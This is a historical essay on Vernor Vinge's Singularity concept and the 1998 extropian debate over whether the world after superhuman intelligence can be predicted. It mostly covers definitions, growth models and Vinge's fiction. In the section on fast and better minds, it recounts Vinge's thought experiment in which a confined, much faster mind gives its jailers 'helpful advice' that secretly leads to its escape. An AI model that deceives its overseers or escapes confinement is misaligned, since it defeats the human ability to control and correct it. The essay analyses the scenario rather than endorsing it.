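# Vinge's Singularity and the 1990s debate over whether the future beyond it can be predicted or planned for

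## The extropians, their mailing list and the meanings of "Singularity"

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics in San Diego, used "technological Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the break in human foresight he expected to follow. According to the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Vinge began speaking about the idea in the 1980s and wrote his first article on it in 1993. In that article, he predicted that the technology would arrive within about thirty years and described the time after it as unknowable.

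Most of the people who argued with Vinge in the 1990s accepted that superhuman intelligence would arrive sooner or later, but they objected to his calling what came after it "unknowable". Many of them expected to be alive when the change came, and some hoped to contribute to it, so their own plans would be undermined if nobody could know anything useful about what followed. Much of the argument took place on the email list of the extropians, a small movement of technological optimists. The fullest debate came in September 1998, when Hanson organised a symposium on Vinge's concept and opened it to everyone on the list.

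### Who the extropians were

The extropians were transhumanists. In *The Transhumanist Reader*, More and Vita-More (2013) describe transhumanism as a class of philosophies whose adherents want to use science and technology to continue the evolution of human life beyond its present form. Max More, a philosopher, co-founded the Extropy Institute, the first openly transhumanist organisation. He published a statement of the movement's principles in its magazine, *Extropy*. Hanson explored in a 1994 article for the magazine what would follow if the first machine minds were uploads, that is, human minds copied into computers.

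"Extropy" is a play on "entropy". The Institute explained it as the search for more intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness, for an open-ended lifespan, and for the removal of "political, cultural, biological, and psychological limits to continuing development". The extropians leaned towards free markets. Alexander Chislenko, an artificial-intelligence theorist who took part in the 1998 exchange, described his ideal future as a free-market version of the "Society of Mind", his former colleague Marvin Minsky's idea that a mind is made up of many simple cooperating agents. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the wider movement, which Bostrom joined in the 1990s, as "fractious", "quasi-utopian" and united by the expectation that accelerating technology would bring drastic social, economic and biological change.

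The extropians had particular reason to take up Vinge's claim. They wanted to remove every limit to development, a programme with no end date, whereas Vinge had set a date a few decades ahead and said that nobody could see past it. An extropian could read his essay as a promise that the programme would succeed or as a warning that having a programme was useless, and probably many read it both ways.

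The question also needed several kinds of expertise. Whether anyone can build a mind better than a human one is a question for programmers and cognitive scientists. How fast the rest of the world would change afterwards is largely a question of economics, and what a lesser mind can know about a greater one is an old kind of philosophical problem. Novelists had a professional interest too, since Damien Sullivan, a member of the list, remarked that the Singularity at its most basic is a science-fiction writer's inability to imagine stories set after a certain level of progress. An email list suited this mix of expertise because each message went to every subscriber and anyone could answer. On 21 July 1998, weeks before the organised discussion began, the programmer Hal Finney posted an essay on whether people could understand posthumans (beings with superhuman intelligence, whether machines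 or altered descendants of humans).

### The exchange of September 1998

Hanson complained that people had held thousands of conversations about the Singularity but had rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it, so he designed a narrower discussion. He explained the procedure in a message to the list on 17 August, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson 1998). He had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's writings, and the 13 responses were already on his website. Vinge was to finish his replies by 1 September, and then Vinge, the commentators and anyone else who was interested would debate on the list for two weeks. The open discussion ran from 6 to 20 September.

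Hanson also invited people well outside the extropian circle, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, and the mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 work underlies much of the subject. None of these four contributed, so Hanson, then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, was the only economist among the commentators, which matters for the argument about growth rates.

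Those who did write had varied backgrounds. Bostrom and More were philosophers. David Brin was a novelist, and Gregory Benford was both a novelist and a physicist. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer and literary scholar, called the event "the Spike", after the shape of an exponential curve. Michael Nielsen worked on quantum computing. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, later became a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the group's most ardent advocate of the Singularity, described his background as computer programming first and cognitive science second.

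*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), a shortened version of the discussion, fills 24 pages of *The Transhumanist Reader* and includes contributions from eight of the thirteen commentators. An earlier edition had appeared in 2000 in *Extropy Online*, the magazine's online successor. Yudkowsky is not among the eight, so someone who knows the debate only from the book misses its most extreme position and what several of the others were arguing against.

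Hanson had little success in keeping everyone on one topic, as fifteen of the list messages show (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). They appear alongside the commentaries on his website. On 13 September Sullivan argued that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the Singularity had already happened, because companies build aircraft and software that no single person fully understands. Three days later Michael Lorrey, another member, argued that it would never happen, because people see further into the future as their own intelligence grows, and the incomprehensible part always stays ahead of them. Both men were using the word in a defensible way, but they were plainly not discussing the same event.

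By 11 September, Hanson had written that many people saw big, fast change coming, but few seemed to agree on what it was or why they expected it. He had tried to avoid this disagreement by limiting the discussion to the views of the person most associated with the word "Singularity", but many participants still preferred to discuss their own concept.

On the morning of 16 September, Hanson forwarded a message in which Vinge stated his view more loosely, in two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Vinge added that everything else was open to speculation. Hanson gave up about half an hour later. He wrote that he had wrongly assumed Vinge had a concept specific enough to hold people's attention, when Vinge seemed to mean only that "big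 changes will come when we get superhumans".

That summary is a little unfair, because Vinge's second point is about how well people could understand the changes, and Hanson mentions only their size. But Hanson was right that the message left out how soon the change would come and how fast it would happen, the things he, as an economist, most wanted to test.

### What the word meant

The oldest relevant use of "singularity" comes from a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in his 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes Ulam's recollection that they had discussed the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. In this passage,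 Ulam doesn't mention thinking machines, and he describes the end of a familiar way of life without claiming that what follows is impossible to predict.

I. J. Good's 1965 idea is more specific. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

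The argument depends largely on the word "all" in the definition, because a machine that surpassed people at chess and algebra but not at engineering would not start a series of better machines. The argument also doesn't establish how quickly machines would improve, since one that can design a better successor might still need a year or a century to do it. Good thought it more probable than not that a machine that met the definition would exist within the twentieth century. Hanson quoted that prediction at the head of his own commentary two years before the century ended.

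The word itself comes from mathematics, and the mathematics has caused some confusion. A simple growth model shows why. Let X be the stock of knowledge or technology, and let it grow at the rate

X′ = gX^φ

where g is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. X doubles at regular intervals and becomes enormous, but on any given date it is finite, and the curve has no special point anywhere. If φ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With φ equal to 2, for instance, the solution is

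X(t) = X₀ / (1 − gX₀t)

where X₀ is the starting stock, and X goes to infinity at the finite time t = 1/(gX₀). That is a singularity in the strict sense. Sandberg notes that hardly anyone believes in literally infinite progress, and that the name has nonetheless led some people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He thinks the dismissal too quick. A model of this kind can fit real growth quite well up to some date, after which factors outside the model take over.

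Sandberg had already tried to sort out the word in the 1990s, and Broderick's commentary in More and Vita-More's collection reports the result. Sandberg distinguished three versions:

- the Transcension, in which people become more than human, through augmentation or uploading, and turn into something completely different and unknowable;
- the Inflexion Point, where the long upward curve of progress tips over and begins to slow;
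- the Wall, or Prediction Horizon, a date after which people cannot predict or understand much of what happens, because it gets too strange.

Unlike the other meanings, the Inflexion Point defines the Singularity as the moment when growth stops accelerating. The usual model is logistic growth, X′ = r(K − X)X, where r is a growth rate and K is a ceiling, such as the total amount of useful knowledge. Growth looks exponential at first, is fastest when X reaches half of K, and then slows. This is close to the opposite of runaway growth, yet Sandberg lists the extropians' own FAQ among the places where the word has this meaning.

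In his commentary, Bostrom instead separated and labeled three claims that people had combined under the name "Singularity". Verticality is "a point in time at which the speed of technological development becomes extremely great". Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. Unpredictability is a point in time beyond which "we can predict nothing", except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom had the impression that Vinge believed all three, but could not tell whether all three were part of the definition.

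The difficulty appears in the first lines of *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013), a reprint of the 1993 essay. Vinge first calls the acceleration of technological progress the central feature of the century, and two sentences later he names the coming creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the precise cause of the change he foresees. The acceleration is a trend that economists might measure, while the creation of a superhuman mind is a single event, which might interrupt the trend or simply be its next stage.

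Bostrom's labels are useful because some of the three claims can be true while others are false. For example, he considered a world with mature nanotechnology (factories that build almost anything molecule by molecule) but no superintelligence. Technological progress there would be very fast by the standards of 1998, but he thought there would be no Singularity, because human engineers would need years to work through the enormous design problems. He thought superintelligence without nanotechnology might well count as a Singularity, even though nobody could rebuild the physical world in a few days.

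Vinge and Bostrom agreed on one sense of "Singularity" and disagreed on another. Bostrom wrote that he was in close agreement with much of what Vinge had said, and he regarded the Singularity as one of the more likely scenarios. Both would have said that machines would probably come to exceed human intelligence. Going by his 1993 wording, Vinge would also have said that people could predict nothing about the world afterwards. Bostrom thought that some predictions were fairly safe, such as that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He noted that if the first two claims came true and Unpredictability failed, one could say either that there was no Singularity or that there was one and Vinge had mistaken its nature. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past one another.

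Evidence that progress will be gradual counts against Verticality but not against Unpredictability, since a mind that took two hundred years to develop could be as hard to understand as one that appeared overnight. Much of the 1998 debate consists of good arguments against one of the three claims, but their writers or readers took them to be arguments against the whole idea.

The word continued to acquire meanings, and by 2009 Sandberg could list nine. He sorted them into three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He credited this division to Bostrom's 1998 commentary and Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on the three major Singularity schools.

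### The King James version

On the evening of 18 September 1998, near the end of the two weeks, Yudkowsky sent the list a lighter account of the confusion, a parody of the Bible in nineteen verses. In the parody, the Singularity exists from the beginning and is then revealed to one profession after another, and each man sees it "as if he himself had invented it".

In the parody, Vinge, a mathematician, sees the Singularity as self-referential and therefore unknowable, so the old models break down. Eric Drexler, a nanotechnologist, expects complete control over the structure of matter, and also very fast minds, because he is used to working with billionths of a second. Hanson, an economist, finds that it violates every economic law he knows and concludes that it will proceed at a rapid but knowable pace, like other revolutions. Yudkowsky includes himself as a "cognitive engineer" who loves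 intelligence and so exalts the Singularity above everything else. The science-fiction authors have seen bad books crowd theirs off the shelves and the government botch the space programme, and they predict that only a few people will enter the Singularity while others get in the way. Nielsen, a quantum theorist, asks about probabilities. The people who study the spread of ideas grow suspicious because they hear one more apocalypse. Many of the disputants in the parody have an amateur's grasp of the others' fields, but each places the most confidence in his own.

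A serious thought lay behind it. About two hours earlier, in another of the messages from Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky had told Hanson that he knew of nobody with enough knowledge of every field to project the whole curve, and that the technical experts, himself included, all seemed to trust their own discipline not to fail. He vouched for the software himself and relied on Drexler for the fast hardware.

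The joke fits some of the participants very well and others badly. Benford, a novelist, did write that most of humanity would not take part and that those who did would have to guard against the envy of the rest. But Bostrom and More, both philosophers, disagreed about how suddenly the change would come. More, who was not an economist, relied on the slowness of institutions and markets, much as Hanson did.

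## Vinge's argument from superhuman intelligence to an unknowable future

Vinge first ran into the problem as a writer of fiction, although Yudkowsky's parody cast him as the mathematician. When Jayme Lynn Blaschke interviewed him for the magazine *Strange Horizons* in 2003, he said that his mathematical background gave him no special qualification for drawing such conclusions. He liked both hard science fiction, which keeps to plausible science, and stories on the scale of galactic history. By his own reasoning, he could no longer combine the two, because anyone who built an interstellar empire would probably be posthuman, unlike him and his readers.

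### The problem in the stories

The difficulty goes back to "Bookworm, Run!", the first story Vinge sold in the United States, which *Analog* published in 1966. Olson's *Singularity*, a reader's survey of Vinge's career, summarizes the plot. A secret government laboratory has used a computer to raise a chimpanzee's intelligence to the human level, and the chimpanzee mostly wants to read. The ending touches on how radically such a technique might change the world. Vinge later said that he once tried a similar story about a human with amplified intelligence, and that John W. Campbell, *Analog*'s editor, rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

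The chimpanzee works as a character because amplification raises his intelligence only to about the level of Vinge and his readers. A human who gained as much would reach a level of intelligence Vinge had never experienced. Campbell's objection was about writing such a character, and it left open whether such a person could exist.

In "True Names" (1981), Vinge took two characters some way past the human level. Roger, a hacker who goes by Mr. Slippery online, and his ally Ery take over a large share of the world's computing power to fight an enemy, the Mailman. For a while they have "a sensory bandwidth thousands of times normal", enough to hear ten million telephone calls at once. According to SciFi Mind, they come close to being gods, able to manipulate almost any institution, and then give the power up. Vinge describes what it might feel like to take in that much, including the pain, but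 says less about what a mind would do with it. The Mailman turns out to be an artificial mind that thinks too slowly to hold a conversation. Vinge later cited the story as an example of human-equivalent intelligence on hardware too weak to run it at human speed.

Vinge first used the word "singularity" for the larger idea in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity", although Hanson dated the first article to 1993. The entry for *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the column's main passage, in which Vinge predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own. When that happens, he writes, history will have reached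 a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He adds that a writer who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough that the world stays intelligible.

A black hole can illustrate two kinds of ignorance. The event horizon is the boundary around it that no light or other signal can cross outwards, so an observer outside has no data from within. The singularity is at the centre, where the known equations of physics no longer work, so even an observer with data would have no theory to apply to it. Vinge's column refers to the centre. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, also starts there, with Stephen Hawking's remark that the laws of science break down at that point, but then writes of the decades beyond an "imagined event horizon". Neither kind of ignorance is complete, since astronomers outside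 a black hole can still work out its mass and spin.

Vinge later explained "singularity" more mildly. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that the word's mathematical sense suggests a place where the rules profoundly change, though nothing there has to become infinite. He took from physics the idea that what comes afterwards is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier technological advances. "Less knowable" is much weaker than "impenetrable" and close to the wording he had sent to Hanson in 1998.

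*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids the problem by skipping the event. Its characters emerge some time after 2250 from long periods in "bobbles", devices that isolate them from the passage of time, and find that the rest of humanity has vanished. They piece together evidence that innovations that used to take years began arriving in months and then in days, until the record stops. One group of slightly enhanced people in the early twenty-third century distils antimatter from the sun. Two years later, a slightly more intelligent group finds such projects boring. As Brand reports, the characters define the Singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and the new models are beyond their intelligence. Vinge never shows what happened to everyone. SF Encyclopedia says only that the novel implies a Singularity, and compares it with stories such as Greg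 Bear's *Blood Music*, in which people immune to the transformation witness it.

The novel sets the disappearance more than two centuries ahead, but in a 1985 afterword Vinge predicted that the real event would happen within his readers' lifetimes.

Vinge felt he had to invent new physics to put characters of human intelligence in the far future. The galaxy in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) is divided into zones that limit how intelligent a mind can become. Superhuman minds cannot exist in the Slow Zone, where Earth lies. Technology can go further in the Beyond, and godlike minds can exist in the Transcend. According to the introduction on Macmillan's page for the book, whole civilisations from the upper Beyond tend to transcend and so drop out of the stories below them. More, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, calls the zones a clever way round the difficulty of writing fiction in the face of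 the Singularity. Vinge told Blaschke they were a "gimmick" that gave him "a very tunable restriction on progress".

### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge set out the full case in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) opens with the forecast that superhuman intelligence will become possible within thirty years and that the human era will end shortly after. *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version that winter.

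He gives four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- someone develops computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman entity;
- the links between people and computers become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

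Vinge counts the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as a further reason for confidence. It adds some support, but less than it seems to, because he says three of the four routes depend largely on better computer hardware. If hardware stopped improving, those three would probably fail together and leave only the biological one.

Vinge also based his dates largely on hardware, since computer performance had followed what he calls "an amazingly steady curve" for several decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been promising the same thing for thirty years. To keep his own forecast from moving further into the future as time passed, Vinge gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

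Vinge reports a disagreement over how far computer hardware was from matching the human brain. At a Thinking Machines Corporation workshop in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks, a minority believed that the largest computers of the day were at most a thousand times less powerful than the brain. The majority accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people believed, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles in power every eighteen months, closing a gap of a thousand takes about fifteen years and closing a gap of ten billion takes about fifty.

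Moravec's range, counted from 1992, runs from 2002 to 2032, nearly the same as Vinge's window. The match is a little awkward for Vinge, who also thought that matching the brain's raw power would not be enough. He expected the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. A window so close to the hardware estimate leaves little time to develop the software, unless one of the routes that start from human minds reaches superhuman intelligence first.

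Vinge then goes from human-level machines to superhuman ones in a single sentence, writing that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt" that they can construct more intelligent beings soon afterwards. In *Singular Visionary*, a Wired interview, he calls this "only a small leap to imagine". He quotes Good's argument about machines that design better machines, but Good starts from a machine that already surpasses every human being, so Good's argument doesn't cover how people would get from a human-level machine to a superhuman one.

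### From faster thinking to a runaway

Vinge argues that progress will be much faster once greater-than-human minds drive it. Natural selection tests variations on live animals over many generations, so that "the world acts as its own simulator". People can instead imagine what would happen if, for example, they stepped onto a ledge, and Vinge reckons that this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations at much higher speed would outpace people just as people outpace natural selection, and the resulting world would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals.

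This analogy includes a mechanism that is sound within limits. Testing an idea in a model usually takes less time than testing it in the world, but this advantage lasts only while the model is accurate. A very fast mind that needs an unmeasured fact must still wait for someone to measure it.

For a runaway, faster progress must also include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale", as Vinge expects it will. If the first superhuman designers take two years to produce their successors, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the waiting times are two years, one year, six months and so on. Their total is no more than four years, however many generations there are. If every generation took two years, forty of them would take eighty years. Vinge calls the process an "exponential runaway", but if each generation improves on the last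 by the same factor, the shrinking intervals make growth faster than exponential.

So a great deal depends on whether the intervals shrink, and Vinge gives little support for that. He writes that there "seems no reason why" progress would not work this way, which leaves doubters to find one. One possible reason, which he doesn't discuss in the essay, is that better minds may be harder to design, so that each generation of designers is more capable but has a harder job.

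Vinge writes that the change may come "in the blink of an eye", and that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, will probably come in the twenty-first century. He cites Bear's *Blood Music*, which depicts the major changes happening within hours. He thinks the change may well surprise even the researchers responsible for it, and he imagines one of them protesting that all the previous models were catatonic and that the team was only adjusting some parameters.

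### The opaque wall

People may be able to understand even a fast change, so Vinge needs a separate reason to say they could not understand what follows. His first evidence comes from his own field, hard science fiction, whose writers try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. Over the decades, he says, more and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed their most extravagant inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future. Galactic empires had already come to seem posthuman, and by 1993 even interplanetary ones did.

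This is honest testimony from someone who had spent more than ten years looking for ways round the wall, but it is better evidence about fiction than about the future. A novelist has to give a character motives, conversation and a point of view that readers can follow. Predicting whether posthumans would use more energy than people do, or would leave the solar system, requires none of these.

Vinge gave a more general reason in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Once human-equivalent intelligence exists, he said, "the creative impetus would not be from us", so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". He used the same point to distinguish his idea from that of von Neumann, whom he read as expecting technology simply to become so advanced that the situation was unknowable. The argument has some force, because predicting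 an invention in detail more or less means inventing it, and nobody can do that on behalf of a better inventor. It is weaker against predictions that do not depend on the details. Weak chess players cannot predict which move a grandmaster will make, but they can predict with some confidence that the grandmaster will beat them.

Vinge supports the rest of his argument with comparisons to animals. He writes that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He asks what happens a month or two after the event, or a day or two, and answers, "I have only analogies to point to", choosing the rise of humankind. That analogy illustrates how large the difference between posthumans and people might be, but it can't establish that the difference will be that large, because whether posthumans would be to people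 what people are to chimpanzees is the point in question.

Vinge worded his conclusion in stronger and weaker ways, and much of the later argument depended on the difference. The strong unknowability claim is that humans can know nothing useful about the world after the Singularity. The weak unknowability claim, which Vinge made in a 1998 message, is that progress will be "qualitatively less understandable" than it was in the past. He made the strong claim when he told Wired that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In his interview with Blaschke, he called the world after the Singularity "intrinsically unknowable" near the start and "probably unknown" further on. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, he wrote that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm". He does not seem to have moved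 steadily from one version to the other.

### Fast minds and better minds

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler, like Vinge, expected superhuman machines, but he thought people could confine them and examine their results safely. Vinge disputes this in his essay by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's time, he says, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to an escape.

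At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about half a minute for the jailers, so they would have very little time to consider the advice.

The prisoner in this story has an ordinary human mind that runs fast, which Vinge calls "weak superhumanity". He thinks such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks would give it more than 50,000 years of experience. Elsewhere in the essay, he says that a mind of fixed capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years, which the prisoner would live through in a day or two of outside time.

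"Strong superhumanity" means a mind that is better in kind, though Vinge admits that it is hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like. He asks whether a dog whose mind ran enormously faster would gain any human insight after "a thousand years of doggy living", and expects the answer to be no. On this view, speed lets a mind do more of what it can already do, but some thoughts remain beyond it. Vinge says most speculation about superhuman intelligence follows the weak model, in which minds are only faster. He thinks the best guesses about the world after the Singularity come from thinking about the strong one.

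The distinction between weak and strong superhumanity exposes a gap in Vinge's argument. Weakly superhuman machines would plausibly follow human-equivalent ones, since the same program would run faster on the next generation of hardware. But the unknowable future depends on strong superhumanity, and Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind suggests that speed alone would not produce it. If the dog could live through a thousand years at high speed without gaining any human insight, perhaps a human mind sped up in the same way would gain no posthuman insight.

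In the original version of the essay, but not the *Whole Earth Review* version, Vinge adds in brackets that things might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before running it fast. But then the achievement is the rewiring, which a more intelligent being does for the dog. People would have to rewire themselves, or build a better mind from scratch, without such help. They may well manage it, because people study brains and design machines, which dogs don't do. That is a reason to expect strong superhumanity, but also to doubt that people would be to posthumans what dogs are to people.

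### Minds that copy, merge and change size

Towards the end of the essay, Vinge describes some features of strongly superhuman minds. This is the closest he comes to arguing that such minds would be strange and different in kind from ours, instead of just illustrating it.

Vinge starts from the most favourable case he can imagine. People become their own successors, those who prefer to stay as they are receive kind treatment, and anyone can live as long as the universe lasts. A mind that stays at the same capacity will eventually repeat itself, so one that lives indefinitely has to grow. He asks what "fellow-feeling" such a mind, once great enough, could have for the soul it started out as. It would still contain all of its earlier self, along with vastly more. An immortal person may therefore gradually become someone else, with no death or accident to mark the change.

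High-speed networks bring on the same problem sooner. Speech and writing carry very little compared with what goes on inside a head, which helps keep people distinct from one another. Vinge expects strongly superhuman entities to communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech. Parts of a self could then be copied and merged, and a self-aware mind could grow or shrink to suit the problem in front of it. He thinks such a mind would probably be a Society of Mind in Minsky's sense, with some very competent components. Sharing between two minds could range continuously from a few words to nearly everything, with no obvious point at which two selves become one.

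Vinge says the new era would be too different to fit the usual frame of good and evil, which depends on "isolated, immutable minds" with only low-bandwidth links between them. Promises, punishment and fairness all require someone who remains the same person long enough to keep a promise or serve a sentence, so a judge would have trouble deciding whom to imprison if a thief merged with two honest people before the trial.

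The same reasoning applies to forecasts, because most forecasts about people assume that selves are separate and lasting. An economist who predicts that a shortage of workers will raise wages assumes that nobody can copy a worker a thousand times overnight. A political scientist who predicts an election assumes that the number of voters won't change much during the count. If minds can copy and merge, forecasters can't rely on these assumptions. Vinge gives a specific reason why some familiar models would fail, which the comparison with animals does not. But other assumptions might still work, and in a 1994 article on uploads, Hanson had already tried to reason about a world with copied minds.

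Vinge describes the era after the Singularity as beyond human understanding, but he still makes several predictions about it. He expects it to have high-bandwidth networks. He thinks that much of what people value, including knowledge, memory and thought, "need never be lost", and that the new world will fit a tradition of change and cooperation older than humanity. He also thinks that some notions of ethics would still apply. These might include rules that distinguish self from other by the bandwidth of the connection between them, or Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrases as treating your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. These predictions are inconsistent with the strong unknowability claim but fit the weak one quite well.

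### What people could still do

Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the Singularity. He writes that if it can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. This argument rests on incentives rather than analogy. It assumes that the advantage comes in small steps, each worth having on its own, and that no agreement between governments could hold.

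Vinge extended his argument to safety. The makers of a superhuman mind might lock it up or build rules into it, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous models. He still found Asimov's dream wonderful and imagined a world full of "benevolent gods", though he said one of his wishes might be to become one of them.

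If these measures fail, the results could be "pretty bad". Human extinction is one possibility, but Vinge suggests it may not be the most frightening. A posthuman world would still have plenty of uses for minds of about human ability, such as running parts of larger minds or controlling everyday devices. Some of these minds might do nothing but process signals. Others might seem very human but be so dedicated to their task that in 1993 they would have been put in a mental hospital. Here too he is reasoning from how people treat animals.

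But he also writes that "we are the initiators". He argues that small things set off even the largest avalanche, and that people are free to set initial conditions that lead to less hostile outcomes. He concedes that the right nudge may be hard to identify. He has to concede this, because preferring one set of initial conditions to another means claiming at least some knowledge of where each would lead.

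The way to influence the outcome that most interested Vinge was intelligence amplification, which means raising human intellect through computers, networks or biology instead of building a separate artificial mind. He thought this "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure artificial intelligence because the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings, so engineers could build on a working mind without first discovering how minds work. As a precedent, he cited A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life that grew as crystals, and Lynn Margulis's view that mutual dependence between organisms drives much of evolution. He also claimed that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could already get the top score on any existing written intelligence test.

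Vinge devoted much of the essay to a list of practical projects. He wanted teams of humans and computers to enter chess tournaments. He also wanted programs that let human intuition guide a machine's search through possible solutions, and "decision support" systems in which the user and the program advise each other. For groups of people on a local network, he proposed something like a "Rules of Order" to make the team more effective than its members. Of all the projects, he thought the use of the Internet as a combined human and machine tool was advancing the fastest and might bring on the Singularity before anything else.

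Vinge's biological proposals are bolder. A direct link into the brain that carried even 100 bits a second would help stroke victims who could otherwise only choose from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of vision and place a huge web of electrodes precisely. Because adding such a link to a fully developed brain looked nearly impossible, Vinge suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the connection. He expected advances in this field and in artificial intelligence to help each other, so he did not ask anyone to cut artificial intelligence research.

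Vinge had hoped that this survey would turn up some clearly safer approaches, but it did not. Amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", as one of his informal reviewers pointed out. Humans have also evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly. A mind that engineers built from scratch might turn out more benign than an amplified human whose core still rests on "fang and talon". After several pages recommending the work, Vinge felt sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

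### How Vinge thought he could be wrong

"Well, maybe it won't happen at all", Vinge writes of the Singularity, and he describes what that would look like. He begins with two philosophical objections. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that human understanding involves something no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher John Searle had argued that running a program is not enough for genuine understanding. Vinge calls both arguments widely respected and doesn't try to refute them, noting only that participants in the 1992 workshop generally agreed that minds can exist on non-biological substrates.

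The other objection is that neurons might do far more computing than most people assumed, which would leave existing hardware ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Vinge thought this could prevent the Singularity altogether rather than delay it by some decades, because hardware would not keep improving by itself. Each generation of chips is more complicated than the last, and if nobody could automate the design work, performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful machines but no way to improve them further. Digital devices might run so smoothly that they seemed analogue, but nothing would ever "wake up".

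Vinge thought people would probably see the result as a golden age, but also that it would be the end of progress. He was following the biologist Gunther Stent, who had forecast such a plateau in a 1969 book. Stent had named the arrival of transhuman intelligence as one development that would be enough to upset his forecast, so both men thought the outcome depended on whether such intelligence would arrive.

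Each of these possibilities would keep superhuman intelligence from arriving. Most of Vinge's critics on the Extropians list wanted to discuss a different possibility, that it would arrive and people could still say something useful about what came next. Vinge's essay contains no comparable account of how that might happen.

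## Yudkowsky's stronger claim, and the charge that it ended inquiry

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion from Vinge's idea than Vinge usually did. He grew up in the 1980s and 1990s hoping to upload his mind, walk through the worlds of his favourite novels and build his own planet. Then he borrowed Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from the library and read that the world would "pass beyond our understanding". In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the list, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled thinking first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

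A few months later he published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it on 18 November 1996 in a message, *Sites* (Yudkowsky 1996), where he said he was trying to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". He also promised to explain why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity, and offered an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. In the essay he claimed that problems are hard only relative to a certain level of intelligence. Some "impossible" problems would be obvious to a mind slightly above that level, and all of them to a mind well above it.

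### Why he answered "Mu"

Yudkowsky gave the reasoning more fully in his 1998 commentary for Hanson's symposium. He listed the questions central to debates about the Singularity and answered each. He said that it would happen and that people could not avoid it. When he came to what life would be like afterwards, he answered "Mu", a Zen Buddhist term for rejecting a question that rests on a false assumption.

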